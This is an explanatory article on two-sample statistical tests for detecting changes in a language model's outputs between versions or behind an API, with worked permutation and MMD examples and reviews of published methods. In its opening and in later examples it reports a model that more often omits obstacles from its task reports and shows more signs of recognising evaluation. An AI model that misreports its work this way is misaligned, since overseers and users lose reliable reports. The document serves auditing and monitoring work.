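# Cross-fitted two-sample tests for detecting changes in a model's outputs between versions

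## Two model versions as two samples

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Medical researchers use such tests to compare treated patients with untreated ones. For a language model, the two sets are answers from the version in service before an update and answers from the version that replaced it. Developers update models often, by retraining them or by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of examples). They mostly describe the effect through benchmark scores, but each score is an average over many test questions and can stay the same even when the answers change.

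When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, the models' average scores did not reflect some changes in their behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the release, has a separate page headed "Blocker Deception", and its summary reports the similar alignment scores and the increased omissions in a single item. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through that summary point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more capable, gaining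 5.2 points over its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The increase in omissions would matter to a company whose software reads the model's reports to decide whether a job is finished, but anyone following only the averages would have missed it.

Scores also differ slightly between runs of the same test on an unchanged model, because a language model picks its words partly at random. One coding score in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra went from 57.7% to 57.9% after publication, and Fortune (2026) suggested that a re-run might be the reason. On a test of, say, 500 independent questions, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, much larger than the 0.2-point change. Calculating the standard error requires the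 number of questions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card did not give this number for an internal hallucination benchmark in the same release.

### The null hypothesis

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem an exact form. They had in mind customers who reach a model through an API, an interface to a model running on another company's computers, and who want to know whether that model is the one they think it is, or is still the one it was last month. Write π for the distribution from which prompts come, P(y | x) for the probability that the old version gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the same probability under the new version. The tester collects N prompt-and-answer pairs from each version, drawing the prompts from π both times. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, is

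H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y.

Under the null hypothesis, both versions give each possible answer with the same probability on every prompt that π can produce. Almost any retraining changes these probabilities at least slightly, so some tests allow a tolerance, the largest difference that the tester is willing to ignore.

A "version" here means everything that determines how the model answers a prompt: the weights (the numbers learned in training), any standing instructions, and the settings that control the random choice of words. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce omissions about obstacles. Astra with and without those instructions counts as two versions, although the weights are the same.

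The prompt distribution has to be the same for both versions, because outputs change when the prompts do. Suppose a model refuses 1% of coding prompts and 30% of medical ones, and the medical share of its traffic rises from 10% to 20%, with coding prompts making up the rest. Its overall refusal rate rises from 3.9% to 6.8% without any update to the model. A tester who compares last month's logs with this month's would wrongly report a change in the model.

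π also sets the limits of any conclusion. P and Q can differ wildly on prompts that π never produces, and the null hypothesis is still true. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra in particular, which, in the summary that Mowshowitz discusses, showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation than its predecessor did. A comparison on recognisable test prompts supports a conclusion about recognisable test prompts. A narrow choice of π does not always hide a change, though. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a dataset of computer code, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with those of the original. After one pass through the training data, 42 small optimisation steps, their test already detected the difference more than half the time. An update for one purpose had shifted the answers on an unrelated one.

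A model's weights can change without changing its outputs. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the stored weights but leaves every output probability the same. The reverse also happens. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced outputs from a different distribution than Meta's published weights did. A provider can cause this by storing the weights at lower precision to save money, by watermarking the text, or by getting a setting wrong. In simulations, their test had much less power to detect a copy with 16-bit weights than copies with more coarsely rounded weights. The effect of 16-bit weights on the text is therefore either slight or of a kind that this test misses.

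Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's outputs change. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) repeats a two-answer example from Zhang and colleagues, which applies directly to model versions. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer yes. The old version answers each question at random, with equal probability of yes and no, while the new version always answers yes. Both are right half the time, but the probability of a yes has risen from 0.5 to 1 on every prompt.

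Better models can differ in the same way. Suppose that on 100 two-answer questions, the old version picks the right answer with probability 0.8 each time, while the new one always gets the same 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%, but a user who asks three times and takes the majority answer gets 89.6% from the old version and still 80% from the new one. If a tester pools the answers and records only right or wrong, the two samples have the same distribution, and no amount of data will distinguish them. The tester can detect the difference by keeping each answer with its prompt, as in the null hypothesis above.

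### A permutation test on eight answers

Suppose a tester draws eight prompts, each a task with a hidden obstacle, and randomly assigns four to the old version and four to the new. A grader who does not know which version wrote each report scores it from 0 to 10 for how fully it mentions the obstacle. The old version's reports score 9, 8, 7 and 5, and the new version's score 6, 4, 3 and 2. A permutation test can be used to test whether the versions differ.

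1. Fix a test statistic in advance. Here it is the difference between the two mean scores, ignoring its sign: 7.25 − 3.75 = 3.5.
2. Work out what the null hypothesis implies about the labels. If both versions answer from the same distribution, the eight scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them. Given these eight numbers, every way of attaching four "old" labels and four "new" ones was equally likely. There are 70 ways.
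3. Compute the statistic for all 70.
4. Count those at least as large as the observed 3.5. There are four: the real labelling, the one that exchanges the 5 and the 6 so that the old version has the top four scores, and the mirror images of both.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is 4/70, or 0.057. The tester reports a change only if the p-value is no larger than the level, alpha, which is the highest probability of a false alarm that the tester will accept. At the customary level of 0.05, the tester would not report a change.

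The procedure does not assume normally distributed scores or a large sample. With only four answers per version, however, few p-values are possible. The p-value falls below 0.05 only when all four scores of one version lie above all four of the other, which gives 2/70, or 0.029. When no two scores tie, this is also the test's true false-alarm rate, which is acceptable because the 0.05 level is an upper limit.

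Ten answers per version already allow 184,756 labellings, so testers use a random selection of them for larger samples. A tester who can still query the old version can instead draw both samples from it repeatedly and see how the statistic varies when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times in their main simulations. Shuffling the labels avoids these extra queries but may reduce the test's power.

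Power is the probability that the test reports a change when there is one of a stated kind and size. After a drastic update, half of the new version's reports might score lower than anything the old version would write, while the other half score as before. The test on eight answers would detect this change about 15% of the time. (All four new scores must fall below all four old ones. The chance that all four new reports come from the worse half is 1/16, and cases where some come from the other half but still score below the old ones bring the total to 0.146.) A result that is not significant on a sample this small is therefore weak evidence that the versions agree. Power grows with the number of answers and the size of the change, and for a given change it can depend heavily on the statistic.

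### Asking both versions the same prompts

Much of the variation between answers comes from the prompts. In the design above, chance spreads this variation unevenly across the two versions. A paired design removes it from the comparison by having both versions answer every prompt. For example, six prompts might have these scores.

| Prompt | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
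| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the null hypothesis, the two answers to each prompt are exchangeable, so the tester may swap version labels within a prompt but not between prompts. Six prompts allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of swaps. Only two of them, no swaps and all swaps, give a mean difference as large as the observed 1 point in either direction, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. If the same twelve scores had come from twelve separate prompts, six for each version, the tester would have had to shuffle the labels across all twelve. Of the 924 possible labellings, 556 give a difference of at least 1, so the p-value is 0.60. The one-point drop is the same in both analyses, but in the second it is small relative to the spread of the scores, which run from 1 to 9.

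Pairing limits the test when there are very few prompts. Four prompts allow only 16 patterns of swaps and a smallest p-value of 0.125, so the test can never reject at level 0.05. A tester can also take several answers per prompt from each version and shuffle the labels among all answers to the same prompt.

The idea appears in related problems. Chen and Lei test whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match reality. They pair each real input with its real label in one sample and with a label drawn from the classifier's probabilities in the other. The two samples therefore have identical inputs, and the researchers don't need to set aside data to build the second. Gao and colleagues draw prompts separately for each version, but from a list of only 25, and compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

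### From texts to numbers

The toy examples began with scores, but real outputs are strings, and comparing strings directly doesn't work. Each Llama-3 token (a word or piece of a word) comes from a vocabulary of 128,256, so for 25 prompts and 50-token answers, the number of possible prompt-and-answer pairs has 257 digits. The most literal test would count how often the same string appears within one version's sample and how often it appears in both. Gao and colleagues point out that a small sample of long answers may contain no repeated strings. The count is then zero under every labelling, so the p-value is 1 and the test has no power, even if the two models' outputs are completely different.

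So the tester needs a measure on which different outputs can be similar. One way is to score each answer by its length, whether it passes an automatic check, or a grader's mark. Another is to score each pair of answers for similarity, for instance by counting the positions where both have the same token, and then check whether answers from one version are more similar to each other than to answers from the other version. Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Gao and colleagues estimate, is computed from pairwise similarities like these.

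Every reduction discards some information. A pass-or-fail check turns the test into a comparison of accuracies, which can miss changes like those in the two-answer examples above. Grading answers on whether they mention obstacles would catch the change that OpenAI described, but it would miss a version that reports every obstacle and has started to flatter the user. Testers usually don't know in advance what an update has changed, so they may be tempted to look at the answers first and pick the reduction that shows a difference.

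### Double dipping

Choosing a statistic and evaluating it on the same data, known as double dipping, makes the p-value invalid unless the calculation accounts for the choice. Suppose the two versions in the eight-answer test are identical, and the tester computes 20 unrelated scores for each answer, such as length, politeness and number of hedging words. Any one score chosen in advance has a 1 in 35 chance of separating the versions completely, which gives a p-value of 0.029. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (34/35)²⁰, or 44%, and with 100 scores it is 94%. A tester who finds such a score, runs the permutation test on it alone and reports p = 0.029 believes that the risk of a false alarm is below 5%.

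Eight answers can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, ignoring which group is called old. Each score ranks the answers, so it perfectly separates exactly one of those splits, the top four from the bottom four. Twenty scores separate about 15 of the 35 splits, so it would not be surprising if the split between old and new were among them.

This can happen without anyone running 20 formal tests. A tester who notices while reading the answers that the new version seems to apologise more, and then counts apologies in those same answers, has searched a large, unrecorded set of possible scores. A reader who scans a system card for evaluations whose results changed does something similar if the card doesn't indicate how many would have changed by chance.

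The problem gets worse when a machine does the searching. The most flexible two-sample tests train a distinguisher, a classifier that tries to tell old answers from new ones, and treat its success as evidence of a change. If it is given 20 answers from each of two identical versions, and all 40 texts are different strings, a large enough classifier can memorise which label belongs to which and get all 40 right. The probability of doing that by guessing is about one in a trillion, but here the score comes entirely from memorisation. Chen and Lei, whose method relies on a trained distinguisher, list double dipping among the three questions they have to settle before the test is usable.

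One remedy is to keep all the data and repeat the whole search under every relabelling. In the example with 20 scores, the tester would check for each of the 35 splits whether any score separates it. About 15 splits would pass, giving the correct p-value of around 0.4. This takes little compute for 20 scores, but for a neural distinguisher it means retraining the network for each of perhaps 1,000 shuffles. The usual alternative is to train on some of the answers and test on the others, which leaves fewer answers for the test.

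## Tests that use every output and need no split

A tester who fixes the statistic before seeing any answers can use every answer in the test without double dipping. A method that sets answers aside for training has to find a statistic good enough to make up for the smaller test sample. Researchers have proposed several fixed statistics for language models. Some compare whole texts, and the cheapest to run use a single token.

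### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance mentioned earlier, depends on a function called a kernel. The kernel, written k, gives each pair of outputs a similarity score. If the old version has output distribution P and the new one has Q, then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are independent outputs of the old version, q and q′ are independent outputs of the new one, and E stands for the expected value. If the versions have the same distribution, the three expected values are equal and MMD is zero. (Many statisticians write this quantity as MMD², but Gao and colleagues leave out the square.) Each kernel also corresponds to a list of numerical features of an output, and MMD is the squared distance between the two versions' average features.

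With N answers from each version, the estimator replaces the expected values with averages over the available pairs:

M = [Σ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + Σ k(qᵢ, qⱼ)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(pᵢ, qⱼ) / N².

The first two sums run over all i ≠ j, so an answer never forms a pair with itself. The third runs over all i and j.

Gao and colleagues' main test uses the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose each word is one token and both versions report on the same software task. The old version writes "two tests failed", "two tests passed" and "one test failed". The new version writes "all tests passed", "all checks passed" and "all tests ran".

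1. The three pairs of old answers match in 2, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1.
2. The three pairs of new answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3.
3. The nine pairs with one answer from each version have 6 matches in total, an average of 2/3.
4. The estimate is M = 1 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

A permutation test turns this number into a p-value. Of the 20 ways to label three answers "old" and three "new", only the real labelling and the one that swaps "old" and "new" give a value as large as 4/3. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, the smallest possible with three answers per version. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the false-alarm rate of such a test is at most alpha at any sample size.

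### Which differences a kernel can detect

The one-hot kernel gives a pair of answers 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise, which amounts to the literal count of repeated strings described earlier. The all-substrings kernel counts the token sequences that two answers share, wherever they occur. For example, the Hamming kernel gives "all tests passed" and "yes all tests passed" 0 because they have no token in the same position, but the all-substrings kernel counts six shared sequences, from single words up to "all tests passed".

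The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are universal, meaning that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With enough data, a test based on either one can detect any difference. The Hamming kernel isn't universal, because its MMD compares only the probabilities of each token at each position. Suppose the old version labels a message "safe, harmless" half the time and "unsafe, toxic" the other half, while the new version contradicts itself, writing "safe, toxic" and "unsafe, harmless" equally often. Each word still has the same probability in each position, so the Hamming MMD is zero and a test based on it can't detect the change, however many answers are sampled.

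The generality of universal kernels reduces their power in small samples. Suppose that each version has 10,000 equally likely answers to a prompt, and that the two lists have no answer in common. With ten answers from each version, the chance that any string appears twice is below 1%. The one-hot test would need about 140 answers per version for each sample to contain one repeated pair on average. By contrast, a few hundred answers are enough to show that one version begins its answers with "all" much more often than the other.

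Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For Llama-3 8B, with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the Hamming test detected a watermark 100% of the time, weights rounded to 4 bits 93% and weights rounded to 8 bits 79%. With the one-hot kernel, power was 4% to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate that a 5% level allows. The Hamming test rarely detected copies with 16-bit weights, and its power rose slowly with sample size, but other tests reached full power once the samples were large enough. Storing the weights at 16 bits therefore changes the text, mostly in ways that token frequencies by position don't capture.

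### Model Equality Testing on Llama models

Gao and colleagues called their problem Model Equality Testing, and later researchers use the name for the Hamming test. In the main simulations, each prompt was a 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages, and the model continued it for up to 50 tokens. Gao's team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to 1, so each model used its learned probabilities unchanged. With 25 prompts and 250 answers per version, the test had a median power of 77.4% across watermarked copies and copies with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights.

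Power varied a lot around that median. The test always detected 8-bit weights in Llama-3 70B, but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on further Wikipedia passages was easier to detect than the code fine-tuning described earlier. The test also detected every replacement by an unrelated model. When one Llama model replaced another, power ranged from 53% to 100%.

The comparisons between models used characters instead of tokens because different models split text into tokens differently. Longer sequences make differences harder to detect, and power against the 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B fell from 93% to 38%. Reaching 100% took 50 answers per prompt.

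Commercial services usually return plain text too, so the audit of 31 of them also compared characters. It accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so a service failed only if its answers differed from both at the 1% significance level. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 per service. Some of the 11 failures involved large differences. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

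A large MMD often came with a difference in accuracy. On coding problems, MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. In one of the exceptions, the MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy was large even though their accuracies were close. Both failed almost every problem, but Perplexity's model wrote incorrect code and the 4-bit copy wrote nonsense.

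These data come from July and August 2024 and from Llama 3 and 3.1, models that are now more than two years old. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) later found the test much weaker against small changes. They built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 altered copies of five open models. Some copies differ from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is larger when the original is compared with an altered copy than when it is compared with itself. The Hamming test reached 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

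A test with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions did better, at 0.878. It averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so a gain on one question could not cancel a loss on another, as it could in an average score. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost $332 a year, compared with $146 for the Hamming test.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on text features

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduce each text to a number, such as its word count or a sentiment score, and compare the two sets of numbers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the old texts have at most 120 words and 65% of the new ones do, the statistic is at least 0.25. The method needs only the texts, and it can detect changes in spread or shape that leave the mean unchanged.

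In most of the experiments, five GPT-3-era OpenAI models wrote fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and each comparison used thousands of texts per model. To measure sensitivity, the researchers built collections that mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor in slightly different proportions. With 22,000 texts in each collection, comparing word counts always detected a difference of 3 percentage points in the mixture, detected a 2-point difference 84% of the time, and never detected a 1-point difference. Comparing scores on a standard readability measure did not detect even a 10-point difference.

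The test failed at 1 point because, with two collections of 22,000 texts, it needs a gap of about 0.013 to reject at the 5% level, and replacing 1% of the texts can't move either cumulative distribution by more than 0.01. This assumes that the collections shared their other texts. They probably did, because independent samples would have produced false alarms about 5% of the time, and there were none. Two fresh samples from a model don't share texts in this way, so these figures may not apply to an ordinary comparison between versions.

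A tester who doesn't know which feature will change can test them all and divide alpha by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 22,000 texts, this method still detected every 3-point difference but no 2-point ones, so the tester lost little by not knowing the best feature.

Dima and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews under each of three sets of standing instructions. Adding a line about being the saddest model ever, with a request to ignore it, lowered the average sentiment score from 0.584 to 0.420. A version with "happiest" instead of "saddest" also lowered the score, to 0.480. The test detected both changes with p-values below 10⁻²⁴, although the reviews looked ordinary to a reader.

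### Ranking answers against a local copy

A tester who can run the old version locally can learn more from each answer the new one gives. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the model under test for one answer per prompt and the local copy for 100. To score an answer, they use the local copy's probabilities to rank all possible tokens at each position, from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens.

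If the two models are the same, the new answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local ones. Suppose it scores higher than 87 of them and ties with 4. The test then picks a random number between 0.87 and 0.91 as its rank. Over many prompts, these ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n ranks sorted from r₁ to rₙ, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

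ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

Each rank test used 100 prompts, with 100 answers from the model under test and 10,000 from the local copy. The researchers imagined a provider who secretly sends some requests to a different model, and averaged the power over every proportion of diverted requests, from none to all. Against 4-bit copies, the rank test's average power was 0.39 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.64 for Llama-3.2 3B and 0.59 for Mistral 7B. The Hamming test's average power, with the same number of answers from the provider, was 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. Hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the Hamming test.

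Some of the rank test's advantage may come from using 100 prompts with one answer each, while the Hamming test used ten prompts with ten answers each. In the comparisons with commercial services, the Hamming test also rejected Hugging Face's Mistral 7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

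The rank test requires the local model's token probabilities, so outside auditors can use it only for models with published weights. A developer who has kept the old version, however, can use it to check a new release.

### Tests on a single token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Detecting a change from 50% to 51% in one of these probabilities takes tens of thousands of answers if the tester sees only the chosen tokens. Some services also report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which makes the change visible almost immediately.

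The reported log probabilities still vary a little between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues treat this variation as sampling noise. They send the single letter "x" to each version ten times and request one token each time. Each response lists log probabilities for some tokens, and they give any token missing from a response the lowest value in that response. For each listed token, they compute the absolute difference between the two versions' average log probabilities. The mean of these differences is the statistic for a permutation test.

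On TinyChange, this method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the Hamming test, and an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method had more trouble detecting fine-tuning through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, because it changes the model less. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, only 23% of the endpoints (individual model services) that responded returned them.

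The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. Because this rule does not use p-values, its false-alarm rate is unknown. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two providers did not reply, and two others declined to give details.

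Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without log probabilities. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most probable next token. The authors call these prompts border inputs. For two leading tokens, the model's preference for the first is a number g, the difference between their internal scores. At temperature T, the probability of choosing the first is

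1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

At a tie, g is 0 and the probability is one half. If an update moves g to 0.01, the probability at temperature 1 becomes 0.5025, which is nearly impossible to distinguish from one half. At temperature 0.001 it becomes 0.99995, so a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now almost always produces the same one. If one token is already the clear favourite and g moves from 1 to 1.01, the model gives the same token at low temperature before and after the update. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature falls to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights goes to zero if one token leads, and to infinity for almost every such change if there is a tie.

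Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and variation on the server make them common enough to find. To find them, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of these border inputs and later compares a few new answers with them.

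The basic rule reports a change if either sample contains a token that the other lacks. With two equally likely tokens and no change, three new answers are all the same a quarter of the time, so the false-alarm rate for one prompt is 25%. Six answers reduce this to 3%. The experiments instead used the average distance between old and new token frequencies over five prompts, with an adjustable threshold. With three new answers per prompt, this gave an AUC of 0.9 on a larger version of TinyChange, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The Hamming test at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost.

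The researchers then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of them occurred on January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. After a change like this, the tester may have to search for new border inputs. The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same ordinary prompts for every model.

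Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also keep their questions fixed. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. Models have different favourites even when told to choose at random. With five questions and 250 requests, the method detected most substitutions among 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers estimated the cost of an audit for four models at between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, once they had stored the reference answers.

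### A changed model and a changed task

The tests differ in what a rejection means for a user. The table gives the requirements of each in its main experiments.

| Test | What the tester needs | Answers per comparison | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD, Gao and colleagues | Text from both versions | 250 from each | Any |
| Text features, Dima and colleagues | Text from both versions | Up to 22,000 from each | Any |
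| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Text from the new version and a local copy of the old | 100 new, 10,000 local | Any |
| Log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Reported log probabilities | 10 single tokens from each | The letter "x" |
| B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | One visible token and control of temperature | 15 new tokens, 250 stored | Border inputs |
| Choice questions, Miao and colleagues | Text from both versions | 250 new, plus a stored reference | Five fixed questions |

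The first three tests accept prompts from the user's own work, so a rejection shows that the answers to those prompts have changed. The other three use prompts that have no use outside the test. They can detect that a provider has changed something, but not whether the change affects the user. For example, one step of fine-tuning can break a tie at a border input and leave the answers to practical questions almost unchanged. The cause may also be something other than the model. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration, for example by adding standing instructions, sometimes led to rejection when the model was the same.

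A customer who suspects that a provider has quietly replaced a model can still learn a lot from an inexpensive test of this kind. The developer of GPT-6.2 Astra already knows that the weights are new, so it would learn nothing from the test. To find out whether the model now omits more obstacles from its reports, the developer needs prompts with obstacles and a statistic that responds to omissions.

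A single-token test can also miss a change that matters. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 but considered such changes rare. They suggested running the cheap test often and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm.

### Choosing among kernels without a split

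A test on the user's own prompts still requires choosing a statistic. The Hamming kernel did well on Wikipedia passages, but another kernel may work better for a different update. Keeping whichever kernel gives the strongest result on the test data would be double dipping, which *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns against. Two methods, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, use several kernels on all the data and calibrate the test to account for the choice.

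MMDAgg runs a separate test with each kernel and rejects if any of them does, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes. With 20 kernels, a Bonferroni correction would run each test at level 0.0025. That is stricter than necessary, because similar kernels tend to give false alarms on the same data. MMDAgg instead uses resampling to estimate how often at least one test would reject under the null hypothesis, and chooses cut-offs that keep this rate at 5%.

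MMD-FUSE combines the MMD estimates into one number before testing. For kernels with equal weight,

FUSE = (1/λ) log(average of exp(λM)),

where M is the estimate for each kernel and the tester sets λ in advance. Suppose three kernels give 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. Their average is 0.047 and their maximum is 0.10. With λ = 50, the formula gives 0.079, so the kernel with the strongest signal counts most but does not decide the result alone. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains the advantage over a plain maximum: estimates from different kernels can differ greatly in scale and variance, and the softer combination reduces the influence of any one of them. A permutation test then recomputes the combined number for every relabelling, so the p-value takes the search over kernels into account.

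The tester has to choose the list without looking at which answers are old and which are new, but can look at the answers themselves. For example, many kernels have a bandwidth, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The tester can set it from the typical distance between answers in the pooled sample. Relabelling the answers doesn't change that distance, so the permutation test stays valid.

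*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) also starts from a fixed list of kernels, but uses all the data to learn how much weight to give each one. It then corrects the null distribution because the same data is used to learn the weights and run the test.

Computation is rarely a serious problem for these methods. In the experiments of *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), MMD-FUSE used 1,999 permutations of the full sample, none of which required training a new model. Cross-MMD uses no permutations and runs hundreds of times faster, but *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) estimates that it loses about a factor of √2 in power.

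The main limitation of these tests is that combining the kernels on a list doesn't help if none of them responds to the change. A trained distinguisher can find features that nobody thought to include. In the experiments of *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), kernels that a neural network learned from part of the data clearly outperformed simple ones. That paper predates MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, so it does not compare against them.

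Suppose a new version leaves obstacles out of its reports but varies its wording as much as the old one did. Kernels that match tokens may show almost no difference. A distinguisher with enough examples could learn to recognise reports that mention no obstacles, but with only a few examples it may learn accidental features of the training answers that don't recur in the remaining answers.

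## Sample splitting and what it costs in power

Sample splitting means training the statistic on one part of the data and running the test on the other. The p-value is then valid however badly the training went, but the smaller test sample reduces power.

### Training on one part, testing on the other

1. Divide the answers at random into a training part and a test part, each with answers from both versions.
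2. Train the distinguisher on the training part. It learns to give high scores to answers that look like the new version's.
3. Freeze the distinguisher and score every answer in the test part.
4. Compare the old and new scores, for example by their averages, and compute a p-value.

Suppose the test part has four answers from each version. The old answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the new ones score 0.55, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Of the 70 ways to assign the old and new labels, only the real one and the one that swaps 0.55 and 0.6 put the new average at least this far above the old one. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

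The same pattern of scores gave a p-value of 0.057 in the first permutation test on eight answers, because that test also counted equally large differences in the opposite direction. Here the training has already determined which version should score higher, so only differences in that direction count as evidence. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) recommends a one-sided test for this reason.

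Their title refers to the witness function. In the strict sense, this is the function, out of some class, whose average differs most between two distributions. Kübler's team uses the name for any scoring function trained to separate the samples, and gives a formula for the power of the resulting test. If the test part has n answers from each version, the average scores differ by D, and the scores have standard deviation σ in both versions, the formula becomes

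power ≈ Φ(z_α + √(n/2) × D/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_α is the value it falls below with probability α, which is −1.645 at the 5% level. With 100 test answers per version, the test has 41% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and 68% power to detect a difference of 0.3.

Power therefore depends on the ratio D/σ, so Kübler and colleagues train the witness to maximise that ratio. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a simpler way to do this, in which the tester labels the training answers 1 or 0 by version and fits a function that predicts the labels with the smallest squared error.

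### Why the p-value stays valid

Suppose that training can end in any of several distinguishers, g₁, g₂ and so on. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* explains the effect of a split by writing the overall false-alarm rate as a weighted average:

P(reject) = Σ P(reject, given that training chose gᵢ) × P(training chose gᵢ).

After a split, the choice of gᵢ depends only on the training answers, which are independent of the test answers. Conditional on that choice, the false-alarm rate is the same as if the tester had fixed gᵢ before collecting any data. If this conditional rate is at most 5% for every choice, so is the average rate. Double dipping breaks this guarantee because it makes the choice of gᵢ depend on the test answers.

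In the earlier example with 20 unrelated scores, a tester who searched eight answers for a score that separated the versions had a 44% chance of a false alarm. If the tester instead picks the best score on those eight answers and then tests it on eight others, the chance is 1 in 35, or 2.9%, no matter how many scores the tester searched.

The test controls its false alarm rate regardless of the distinguisher's quality. A distinguisher that gives every answer the same score always produces a p-value of 1 in a permutation test, so it detects nothing and raises no false alarms. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) describes a recent method of this type, in which the learned witness also determines the power and sample splitting controls the false alarm rate.

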